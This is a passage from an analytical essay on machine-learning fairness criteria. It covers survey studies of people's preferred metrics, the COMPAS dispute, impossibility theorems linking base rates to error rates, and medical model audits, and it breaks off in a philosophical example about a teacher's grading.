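Model 3's equality is unattractive because the model is worse than model 1 for both women and men. For 1,000 women and 1,000 men, model 1 makes 120 mistakes, model 2 makes 180 and model 3 makes 280. Only model 2 improves on model 1 for women, with 10 fewer mistakes about them but 70 more about men. Participants may have been less willing to accept extra mistakes for the sake of equality when a mistake could kill someone.

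The result fits the idea that preferences depend on what is at stake, but it doesn't show which kind of mistake people wanted to avoid. A needless cancer treatment is worse than a needless doctor's visit for flu, and a missed cancer is worse than a missed case of severe flu. Since both mistakes became more harmful, their relative harm may not have changed much. The two criminal justice versions also differed in more than the amount of harm. The prison version described both a needless sentence and a crime that prison would have prevented, while the bail version mentioned only the $2,000 that a defendant might have to pay needlessly.

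### Mistakenly denied bail

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020) found much more support for equal false-positive rates in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*. They asked 502 people, also from Mechanical Turk, to play a data scientist helping a city choose a bail model. The model would predict which defendants charged with non-violent offences would fail to appear for trial.

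Each participant saw bar charts for two models and compared them on two of these four properties:

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% | 61% in both groups |
| Share granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% in both groups |
| False-positive rate | 45% and 24% | 35% in both groups |
| Use of race | The model uses it | The model doesn't use it |

One model was equal for Black and white defendants on one property but not on a second, and the other model was the reverse. There were six possible pairs of properties, and either group could be the one that did worse, which made twelve versions with about 42 people in each.

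When people chose between a model with equal false-positive rates and one with equal accuracy, 54% preferred equal false-positive rates if the other model had a higher false-positive rate for white defendants, and 57% did if the rate was higher for Black defendants. Only 15% and 18%, respectively, preferred equal accuracy, and the rest were unsure. Harrison and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the anger about COMPAS, which had similar accuracy for both groups but very different false-positive rates.

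The figures shown to participants may have contributed to this result. The model with equal false-positive rates was 79% accurate for one group and 53% for the other, an average of 66% if the groups are the same size. The other model was 61% accurate for both groups. The two models' average false-positive rates were almost identical, so a participant who did not care about equality could have preferred the first model just because it made fewer mistakes.

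Participants also compared equal false-positive rates with equal shares granted bail (demographic parity). When white defendants did worse, 47% preferred equal false-positive rates and 16% preferred demographic parity. When Black defendants did worse, participants showed no significant preference between the two. Participants showed no significant preference in nine of the twelve versions, and at least 24% favoured each side in each of those nine.

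People cared about more than equality between groups. One participant thought a model was unbiased because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each group, but only somewhat fair because 35% seemed a high error rate. In total, 39% of participants rated at least one model this way, as having little or no bias but also little or no fairness. Fairness criteria can't capture this complaint because they measure gaps between groups, not how many people are harmed by a model's mistakes.

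Most participants preferred a human judge to either model. Among those who compared false-positive rates with accuracy, the share was 66% when Black defendants did worse and 81% when white defendants did. The most common reason was that a judge can consider each case individually. But participants had just seen a chart of the models' mistakes and had no such chart for the judge. The bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah showed that whether a judge is the better choice depends on the judge.

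### How similar people gave different answers

Harrison and colleagues think that the way Srivastava and colleagues displayed the predictions may have favoured demographic parity. An invented example shows why. Ten people belong to two groups of five. Three people in group X reoffend, and one in group Y does. Two algorithms each make two mistakes:

| | Flagged in X | Flagged in Y | False positives in X | False positives in Y |
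|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Algorithm 2 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

Algorithm 1 is more discriminatory by demographic parity because it flags only members of group X, but algorithm 2 is more discriminatory by equal false-positive rates because only members of group Y suffer false alarms. Anyone looking at the ten faces can see the first disparity by counting flags. To see the second, they have to set aside the four people who reoffended, count the flags among the rest, and divide by two different totals. After several questions, many people would probably go back to counting flags. Participants in Harrison and colleagues' study could instead read the rates off a bar chart.

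This explanation fits the cancer scenario better than the crime scenario, where 17 of 20 people's answers still matched demographic parity after Srivastava and colleagues had done the arithmetic for them. The wording probably mattered too. "Discriminatory" suggests treating groups differently, and flagging more Black people is the most obvious way to do that. Harrison and colleagues instead asked which model people would choose, and they described false positives as defendants "mistakenly denied bail", which makes the harm to an innocent person hard to overlook.

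The studies also measured different things. Harrison and colleagues made people give up one kind of equality to get another. Srivastava and colleagues' pairs didn't necessarily involve such a trade-off, and none set equal false-positive rates directly against demographic parity. Many people may therefore dislike unequal flag rates when nothing else is at issue, but dislike unequal false-positive rates more when they have to choose.

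### Playing a part

The classroom kit *Value Cards* asks students to take the side of a defendant, a judge or a patient, which neither study did. The roles are adapted from Narayanan's tutorial, and each student gets a card that names a metric to favour. The defendant's metric is the false-positive rate, as before, and the judge's is accuracy, although Narayanan's table assigned positive predictive value to decision-makers.

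The students choose between eight models trained on ProPublica's data, with false-positive rates from 1% to 87%. One is 70.4% accurate, close to the best of the eight, and wrongly flags only 10% of people who don't reoffend. It also misses 65% of those who do. A student following either the judge's or the defendant's card would like this model, but the number of missed cases would alarm many real judges.

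In a larger study of assigned roles in 2022, researchers randomly divided 739 online workers into four stakeholder groups for recidivism prediction and asked each person to rank five models. In their rankings, each group prioritized metrics that fitted its role. Because the assignment was random, the roles must have caused the differences between groups. Participants' backgrounds and attitudes also affected their priorities, in ways that varied by role.

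Telling participants about the other three stakeholders did not change their priorities. We would expect this if preferences depend on stakes, because learning what a judge wants doesn't change what a defendant stands to lose. It could also mean that participants had no reason to make concessions to imaginary people.

We learn less from such experiments when the role description names the metric, as the defendant's card does, because a person who chooses that metric has only followed the instructions. We would learn more if the description covered what happens to a defendant after each kind of mistake and left the choice of metric open.

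Researchers usually write role descriptions by reasoning about what each party would want. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, contrast diagnosis with recidivism prediction much as Paulus and Kent do, but they also consider people a decision affects indirectly. A health insurer, for example, should want few false positives because it doesn't want to pay for needless treatment. But an insurer that pays for a patient's care for years might lose more from a cancer found late than from needless treatment. An experiment that told people playing the insurer to minimise false positives could not show this.

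### Asking who benefits before choosing a metric

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested whether people choose differently if they first think about who gains from a decision. The study took place in a laboratory at the University of Zurich, with 109 participants who had an average age of 23 and a background in science or engineering. They played an employment agency with a limited number of places on a coaching programme. A model predicted which unemployed people would find a job after coaching, and nobody could find one without the coaching.

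About half of the participants chose directly between four fairness criteria. The other 55 answered two questions, and their answers determined the criterion. The first question was who benefits from the decision. 25 people said only those who get coaching and then find a job, 15 said everyone who gets coaching, and 15 said everyone the model is right about. The second question, which concerned the "claim differentiator" described earlier, was whether to compare all job seekers or only those who would find a job after coaching. 31 people chose the narrower comparison.

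The number of people who ended up with each criterion follows from the published totals:

| What should be equal | Model's figures (white, Black) | Chose directly (54 people) | Answered the questions (55 people) | Expected if the 55 answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77%, 72% | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching | 88%, 67% | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Share who get coaching, among those who would find a job | 78%, 69% | 17 | 31 | 28 |
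| Share who get coaching and find a job | 69%, 46% | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Accuracy was the most popular choice without the questions and the least popular with them. Kandul and colleagues conclude that ethical guidance changes the criteria people choose. But three of the six possible combinations of answers lead to the third criterion, because anyone who chooses the narrower comparison gets that result regardless of their answer about benefits. People answering at random would therefore reach it half the time. The actual results don't differ significantly from what random answers would produce, so the questions may have changed which criterion people ended up with without changing their views.

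The third row also seems to use the wrong denominator. Its figures, 78% and 69%, are the shares of people who got coaching who found a job, which is the positive predictive value. The model's other figures imply that about 95% of white and 87% of Black job seekers who would find a job got coaching. The gap between the groups is about the same either way.

After calculating the figures for their chosen criterion, participants rated the fairness of the agency's decisions from 1 to 7. Everyone rated the same decisions, but the average was 4.2 among those who had chosen accuracy and 2.5 among those who had chosen the share who get coaching and find a job. Ratings were lower when the chosen criterion revealed a larger gap. The choice of criterion may therefore have largely determined the ratings, though people who already thought the decisions fair may also have been more likely to choose accuracy.

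### Employers and employees

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, looked for groups of people who made similar choices, without assigning anyone a role. They asked 837 American workers to compare 20 pairs of models that predicted which applicants would be hired. Each question showed ten applicants, with their race, level of expertise, whether they got the job and each model's prediction. From the answers, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics, three of which concerned fairness.

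The respondents fell into five clusters. The two largest, with 745 people in total, showed no clear interest in the fairness metrics. One favoured specificity and the other favoured precision (positive predictive value). The 92 people in the other three clusters had stronger views about fairness but disagreed about what it required.

This study offers a rough test of whether people's real stakes affect their choice, because an employer loses money by hiring an unsuitable person, while an applicant loses most by being wrongly rejected. About 47% of the respondents counted as employees and the rest as employers. Employees made up 45% of the cluster that favoured specificity and 49% of the one that favoured precision, so a person's position at work hardly predicted which of these two clusters they fell into. In the smallest cluster, which wanted the model to select Black and white applicants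 at similar rates, 14 of the 22 members were employees, but 22 people are too few to prove much.

The split between the two large clusters may not be real. In each pair, both models were right about eight of the ten applicants and disagreed about the other two. In every pair this design can produce, the model with fewer false positives has both higher specificity and higher precision, and models with equally many false positives tie on both metrics. No respondent could therefore choose precision at the expense of specificity. The statistical method estimated seven weights from only 20 answers per person, and it may have separated the two metrics even though respondents could not.

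The sample was also unusual. Almost 95% of the respondents had helped develop a machine-learning model, which is true of very few job applicants.

### People with something to lose

The models that participants chose in these experiments had no effect on whether they were detained, treated or hired. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have answered differently if the choice had affected them. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) has the same limitation. It describes a way to build a model around stakeholders' own judgements of fairness, but tests it with COMPAS data on people whom COMPAS didn't affect, and it warns against using the results to change COMPAS.

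More recent work has not filled this gap. *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) presents a tool for choosing a model that predicts credit-card defaults. Credit officers, card users and auditors would mark the decisions they agree with, and the software would infer which metrics each group cares about. Yokota and Nakao leave trials with actual stakeholders to future studies. The patients who judged bowel scans and eye examinations were closer to the decisions they were asked about, but they too chose between hypothetical tests.

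Self-interest might change which model people choose. One of Harrison and colleagues' participants chose the model that was more accurate for white defendants "since I am a white American". Only ten of the 502 mentioned the disadvantaged group when explaining their choice, but the bail decisions were set in an imaginary city, so most participants probably felt they had no personal stake in them.

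A laboratory experiment could give participants a small but real stake without a court's cooperation. A model could predict who would fail a test and exclude those people from a cash bonus before participants took it. Some participants would choose between models before taking the test, and others after learning their score but not the prediction. If the earlier argument about stakes is right, those who know they passed should want a low false-positive rate, and those who know they failed should want the model to flag as few people who failed as possible. The people who set the test and pay for the bonuses should want something different from both groups.

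## Fairness criteria as equality in one party's metric

Most of these experiments asked people to compare a model's results for two groups, which is different from asking how good the model is for any one person. A defendant who expects to stay out of trouble wants a low false-positive rate. If he suspects that the court treats his group worse than others, he will also want to know whether the rate is the same for everyone. The usual fairness criteria take one party's metric and require it to be equal across groups:

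| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Whose question it is |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | A judge who wants to know how often a flag is right |
| Equal false-positive rates | Share flagged among people without the outcome | A defendant who will not reoffend |
| Equal false-negative rates | Share missed among people with the outcome | A patient who is ill |
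| Demographic parity | Share flagged | An observer who sees only the decisions |
| Equal accuracy | Share of correct predictions | Someone who thinks both mistakes are equally bad |

A judge who sees a risk score instead of a yes or no would ask for calibration within groups, so that a 35% risk means the same thing whichever group a defendant belongs to.

Mitchell and colleagues match criteria with people in much the same way. They also explain why an observer might look at the share flagged. Anyone can see from jail records that a court detains one group more often, but no one can see which detentions were needless.

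### Equal but bad

A model can meet any of these criteria and still be terrible. A court that jailed defendants by tossing a coin would have a false-positive rate of about 50% in every group, and a court that jailed everybody would have a rate of 100%, so both would satisfy equal false-positive rates. A model with rates of 10% in one group and 15% in another fails this criterion, but a defendant who would not be arrested again is much less likely to be jailed under it, whichever group he belongs to.

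A model can also have equal false-positive rates among defendants and still harm one neighbourhood more than another. Suppose police arrest 200 harmless people per 10,000 residents in one neighbourhood and 100 per 10,000 in another. If the model wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants from each and the court jails them, 40 people per 10,000 residents will be jailed needlessly from the first neighbourhood and 20 from the second. Mitchell and colleagues warn that checking a model only on the people it scores may miss unfairness in how those people came to be scored.

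### Two answers about COMPAS

The COMPAS dispute was an argument between people who had chosen different rows of the table of criteria. ProPublica published its counts for Broward County in May 2016. They give these figures:

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
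| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates. Besides the gap in false positives, COMPAS missed white reoffenders much more often than Black ones.

Northpointe based its reply on the last row. It said the error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", who doesn't know which defendants will reoffend. It also called the gap a natural result of applying unbiased scoring rules to groups with different distributions of scores. In July, ProPublica conceded that one would expect COMPAS to flag more Black defendants, because a larger share of them had new arrests, but said this was "not the whole story".

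Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap in false-positive rates is wider, about threefold, when only high scores count as higher risk.

ProPublica's other replies were weaker. One used the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The ratio measures how much a flag should raise our estimate of someone's risk, and Black defendants had a higher base rate, so their risk after a flag was higher even though their ratio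 was lower.

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. But ProPublica's model included only a few facts about each person, while COMPAS uses more than 100. The facts ProPublica left out could explain some of the difference.

Later work has largely confirmed the figures on both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at every threshold from ProPublica's upwards, but that error rates differed between the groups across the whole range of thresholds. She also proved that some gap in error rates was unavoidable. The data error that Barenstein found has little effect on the overall error rates, so it is unlikely to explain the racial gap.

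### Why the criteria conflict

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *b*. The model catches all the people with the outcome except those it misses, so the number of true positives is

*N* × *b* × (1 − false-negative rate).

If the positive predictive value is 60%, every 60 true positives come with 40 false positives. In general, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives for each true positive, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Multiplying by this ratio gives the number of false positives. The false-positive rate is that number divided by *N* × (1 − *b*), the number of people without the outcome:

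false-positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false-negative rate).

If two groups have the same predictive value and false-negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both. The first term depends only on the base rate, so if the base rates differ, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives.

Take two groups of 1,000 defendants. In one, 50% would have a new arrest, and in the other 30% would. The model has a predictive value of 60% and a sensitivity of 60% in both:

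| | 50% group | 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 180 |
| False negatives | 200 | 120 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| True negatives | 300 | 580 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| Flag rate | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 76% |

The judge's metric, the share of flags that are correct, is the same for both groups. But a defendant who would not be rearrested is more than twice as likely to go to jail if he belongs to the 50% group. The model is also 16 points less accurate for that group.

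The example also undermines part of ProPublica's explanation. ProPublica said COMPAS had put "too many people" in the high-risk category among Black defendants (59%, when only 51% were arrested again) and too few among white defendants. In the example, the model flags exactly as many people in each group as would be arrested again (500 and 300), but the false-positive rates are still far apart.

A developer can make the false-positive rates equal by letting something else differ. Each row below describes a possible model for the same two groups, with the figure for the 50% group first:

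| What differs | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 40%, 17% | 40%, 40% | 60%, 60% |
| False-negative rate | 20%, 20% | 70%, 30% | 60%, 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 20%, 20% | 40%, 40% | 75%, 56% |

The model in the second row flags harmless defendants at the same rate in each group, and its flags are equally reliable for judges, but it misses 70% of the people in the 50% group who would be arrested again. If their victims mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods get much less protection.

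Northpointe was therefore right that its model could not have satisfied everyone. But the identity doesn't determine which measure must differ, or by how much. If COMPAS had had its overall predictive value (61%) and its overall sensitivity (63%) in both groups, the false-positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of the actual 21. With equal predictive values, COMPAS could also have had equal false-positive rates, but only if it had flagged white reoffenders about 1.6 times as often as Black ones. It actually flagged 52% of white reoffenders and 72% of Black ones.

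### The same conflict for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
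- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

They showed that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof needs only a few lines. If a score is calibrated, 100 people with a score of 30% include 30 who have the outcome. Adding up all the scores in a group therefore gives the number of people with the outcome, and the average score equals the base rate *b*. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Then

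(1 − *b*) × *x* + *b* × *y* = *b*, which is the same as *x* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *y*).

In the 50% group this means *x* = 1 − *y*, and in the 30% group *x* is about 0.43 × (1 − *y*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, both equations can hold only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

Under the exception for equal base rates, scores can meet all three conditions without showing which defendants are riskier. For example, if 40% of each group would have a new arrest, a court could give every defendant a score of 40%. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk scores, including a judge's own estimates, so a court can't avoid it by getting rid of the software.

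Demographic parity can also conflict with the other criteria. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes a hypothetical parole model for 600 white and 200 Black prisoners, of whom 48% and 70% would reoffend. The model flags half of each group, and 90% of the flags are correct in each group, so it satisfies both demographic parity and predictive parity. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, it wrongly flags 10% of the white prisoners and 17% of the Black prisoners. Reoffending rates among unflagged prisoners also differ widely, at 7% for white prisoners and 50% for Black prisoners.

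Leben writes that Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to demographic parity as well as predictive parity. But COMPAS was far from demographic parity, as it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones.

A model like Leben's is possible because predictive parity covers only the people it flags. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider stricter versions of the criteria, which cover every level of a risk score. They show that any two of these three conflict when base rates differ:

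- The scores have the same distribution in each group.
- The scores have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome.
- Each score means the same risk in each group.

Three common fairness criteria conflict when the outcome is more frequent in one group than another. Independence requires the same distribution of scores in each group, separation requires the same error rates, and sufficiency requires that a given score imply the same probability of the outcome. A score can meet independence and separation together only if it is useless for prediction, and separation and sufficiency together only if it predicts perfectly. No score can meet both independence and sufficiency. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s, four decades before the COMPAS recidivism score became famous.

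Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, even when base rates are equal. If the groups' data differ in any way, a model can pass every test on the list and fail one that isn't on it. This is a very demanding idea of fairness, because it counts any difference between the groups' records, even a harmless one, as a possible source of unfairness.

### Equal error rates and different thresholds

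A court with a calibrated score can choose a different threshold for each group. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) looked for the rule that best balances preventing violent crime against the costs of detention. Without any fairness criterion, the best rule is one threshold for everybody. If the court must equalize false-positive rates or satisfy demographic parity, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each group, and the thresholds depend on which criterion applies.

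In one of their illustrations, the court detains white defendants with a risk of at least 10% and Black defendants with a risk of at least 20%. It would therefore detain a white defendant with a 15% risk but release a Black defendant with the same risk. The formula linking thresholds to *W* gives a *W* of 9 for white defendants and 4 for Black defendants. The court would be acting as if a missed violent offender were nine times as bad as a needless detention when the defendant is white, but only four times as bad when he is Black.

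With a single threshold, the court would treat defendants with the same estimated risk the same way, but the two groups' false-positive rates would usually differ. More people in the higher-risk group would be above the threshold, including people who would not have offended. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that, in the Broward County data, equalising the rates can substantially reduce public safety, and aiming only for safety can leave stark racial disparities.

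### Nearly equal rates

Few courts or hospitals would insist that two rates match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, which says that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect. This leaves open how much base rates can differ, or how imperfect prediction can be, within a modest tolerance.

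In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false-positive rate, false-negative rate and predictive value that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When they allowed each measure to differ between the groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many possible combinations whenever base rates differed by less than 20 points. They conclude that meeting several fairness criteria at once is much more achievable than people had believed.

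The two groups in the example differ by exactly 20 points. A model could, for instance, have these results:

| | 50% group | 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 150 of 500 | 84 of 300 |
| False positives | 50 of 500 | 35 of 700 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 70% | 72% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 71% |

Every gap is within 5 percentage points, but the model misses about seven in ten of the people who would be arrested again. A harmless defendant in the 50% group is also still twice as likely to go to jail as one in the 30% group, because a small gap in percentage points can be a large ratio when rates are low.

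The original model doesn't pass with a tolerance either. If its predictive value and sensitivity stay around 60%, letting each differ between groups by the full 5 points still leaves false-positive rates of about 35% and 20%. To catch around 80% of future arrests within the tolerance, a model would need predictive values of about 80% or more, compared with 61% for COMPAS.

Bell and colleagues also tested real data, including exam results and loan records. For each dataset, they checked whether people could be selected in a way that met the criteria if 30% of those selected were mistakes. Their program had access to the outcomes when it selected people, so a positive result doesn't mean that anyone could train a model to do the same.

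A negative result is more informative, because if no selection meets the criteria, no model can. No selection met them in a Ukrainian school exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. No selection met them in the Ukrainian-language exam either, although the rates were only about 6 points apart, at 4% for girls and 11% for boys. A gap of 6 points matters more when one rate is more than double the other, so the 20-point rule is a rough guide at best.

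Base rates can also change in response to the model. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to comply with a rule by weighing how hard it is to comply against the consequences of how they are classified. A designer could then adjust the rewards and penalties until both groups comply equally often, which would remove the conflict between the fairness criteria. But if complying is generally harder for one group, this works only if the stakes are higher for that group. To equalize error rates this way, a court would have to threaten some defendants with more jail than others for the same prediction.

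### When a disease is more common in one group

The arithmetic is the same in medicine, where prevalence often differs between groups. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested four models for detecting transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy, a cause of heart failure that often takes years to diagnose. In their sample, about 20% of Black patients had the disease (59 of 302), compared with about 4% of white patients (103 of 2,666).

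The best model, EchoGo Amyloidosis, analyses ultrasound videos of the heart. Its overall sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 91%. Suppose that both figures were the same for Black and white patients. The results would be:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 50 of 59 | 88 of 103 |
| False alarms | 22 of 243 | 231 of 2,563 |
| Positive predictive value | about 70% | about 28% |

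Ill patients of both races would have the same chance of a diagnosis, and healthy patients of both races would have the same chance of a false alarm. But a cardiologist would find that most flags for Black patients were right, while most flags for white patients were wrong.

Suppose instead that the model had the same sensitivity, 85%, and the same predictive value, 34%, in both groups. By Chouldechova's identity, it would give false alarms to about 40% of healthy Black patients and 7% of healthy white ones. This resembles the COMPAS pattern, though a false alarm here leads to another test rather than a stay in jail.

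Hourmozdi and colleagues reported the flag rate, the predictive value and the false-negative rate for each group. They gave priority to the false-negative rate because American doctors already miss this disease too often in Black patients. The models they audited passed for Black patients by that criterion, under a test that allowed the rates to differ by about a fifth. Only 59 Black patients had the disease, so a false-negative rate of 15% means about nine missed cases, and two or three more could have made the models fail.

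The 59 cases also include only patients whose disease doctors had already confirmed. If doctors miss the disease more often in Black patients, the study leaves out a larger share of the Black patients who have it. A model might do equally well on the diagnosed patients of both groups and still miss the undiagnosed ones it was meant to find.

Other medical researchers also put missed cases first. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, an ethics framework, uses equal sensitivity because a missed case in its example can be life-threatening. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a study of chest X-rays, compares false-negative rates when the model looks for a particular disease. When the task is to predict "no finding", it compares false-positive rates, because a false positive then means the model has cleared someone who is ill. The gaps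 were larger for groups defined by more than one characteristic, such as race and sex.

A single threshold for all patients can produce different error rates in different groups. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review, describes a test in which researchers set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients without the finding would get a false positive, though that rate could differ between groups. They then scored each group by its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. For fluid around the lungs, the score for Black patients was about 11% below the average across groups.

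### Calling a model unbiased

Researchers can reach a reassuring conclusion by looking at only some of the criteria. *Social determinants of healthy aging* describes a model that predicts who will age in good health. It reports no evidence of bias from the ratios of accuracy and positive predictive value between groups. Its own table contains a much larger gap:

| | Black participants | White participants |
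|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 58% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 34% | 81% |

Among people who aged in good health, the model correctly identified 81% of the white participants and 34% of the Black participants. The published figures imply a base rate of roughly 26% and a false-positive rate of about 9% for Black participants, compared with roughly 50% and 40% for white participants. If a health service used the model to give less support to people predicted to age in good health, the high false-positive rate would harm white participants. If an insurer used it to offer those people discounts, the low sensitivity would harm Black participants. Neither accuracy nor predictive value would reveal these problems.

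Small samples can also make a gap hard to detect. In *P-WIN deployment*, a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit caught 83% of these events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The researchers called the model fair because the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.07). But the plausible range for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data were also compatible with a very large gap. With so few events, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence of equality.

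In *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions*, Kaat, Campagna and colleagues (2026) reported several criteria for a model that helps to diagnose autism in toddlers, and the results varied by criterion. False positives were rare but more common in advantaged groups. In a bail court, this would look like a disadvantage for those groups. Kaat and colleagues thought it might instead mean that the model flags too few children from minority groups, who could then miss out on a diagnosis. Only 41 of the 213 toddlers in the validation sample were not autistic, and the researchers divided those 41 by sex, race and cognitive status, so the comparison rests on very few children.

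## Does the wrongly flagged person's complaint settle which criterion is fair?

The impossibility results force courts and hospitals to choose between criteria, and arithmetic can't make that choice for them. In criminal justice, the usual moral argument for equal false-positive rates starts from a harmless person in jail. It has four premises:

1. Fairness depends on the complaints of the people whom a decision burdens.
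2. When a court detains people because of a prediction, those who would not have offended have the weightiest complaint.
3. The false-positive rate measures how exposed such people are to this wrong.
4. People who could make the same complaint should be equally exposed to the wrong, whichever group they belong to.

The false-positive rate should therefore be equal across groups. This argument concerns what people can justifiably complain about, which may differ from what they want, since nearly every defendant wants to be released.

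### Belief and action

Northpointe's defence was that a high score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that this kind of equality concerns what a judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after the mother finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but the disease is fatal without prompt treatment. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. Her belief is the same in both cases, but a mistaken conviction is much worse than a mistaken award of damages.

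If fairness is about action, the people affected seem the right ones to ask, as the first premise implies. This doesn't favour error rates over calibration, because calibration protects those people too. Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, imagines that a score of 8 means an 80% risk of a new arrest for white defendants but only a 60% risk for Black defendants. Judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8 or more. A Black defendant with an 8 then has a 40% chance of not being arrested again, compared with 20% for a white defendant. The judges are in effect treating the two groups differently, by applying a lower risk threshold to Black defendants.

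It is also unclear whom a decision burdens. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would count the effects of crime control on everyone in a minority group, including crime victims. About half of violent crimes in the United States between 2012 and 2015 involved a victim and an offender of the same race, so releasing more Black defendants could harm other Black people. Hellman responds by imagining an exam that too often gives well-prepared men a C. This helps unprepared men who never took the exam, because they face less competition for jobs, but it doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it.

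Hellman is right that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel unfairness to another. But a person attacked by a released defendant also has a complaint, and it may be as serious as the detainee's. Hellman deliberately asks only whether the court treats the Black people it scores fairly compared with the white people it scores. Leaving out victims is harder to justify in an argument that is meant to rest on the most serious complaint.

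### Innocent of a future crime

The second premise gives special weight to defendants who would not have offended. But no defendant has yet committed the crime that the model predicts, so they are not the only ones innocent of it. In the example of 1,000 defendants, the low threshold flags 280 people who would have a new arrest, and a court that jails them is also punishing them for something they haven't done. Long thinks it quite plausible that this violates their rights too. He sets the point aside only because it would mean the court should never detain anyone, which would make the problem trivial. If everyone in detention has the same complaint, the rate to equalise is the share of each group that the court detains, so the argument leads to demographic parity instead.

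A defender of the second premise can reply that harmless detainees have an additional complaint. The court detains people to prevent crimes, and in their case there was no crime to prevent. This is a good reply if, on the day of the hearing, there is already a fact about what each defendant would do if released.

When a doctor tests for a disease, the patient either has it or doesn't, so there is already a fact that makes the result right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that forecasts are different. If a model gives ten people a 70% risk and seven of them reoffend, the model may have been accurate about all ten. Hellman also doubts, in a footnote, that we can call a forecast mistaken just because the event didn't happen, and leaves the problem open.

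If a defendant's conduct depends partly on chance, such as whether an old friend calls, then a man with a 60% risk who would have stayed out of trouble may only have been lucky. He can still complain that a court shouldn't jail people for a 60% risk, but so can everyone else with that risk, including those who would have offended. Unlike theirs, his detention made nobody safer, but no court could have known this in advance, and it is hard to blame a court for failing to act on it.

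### Filbert's grade

Long's main objection is to the third premise. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course. Each paper deserves either an A or a B, and the teacher sometimes gets it wrong:

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
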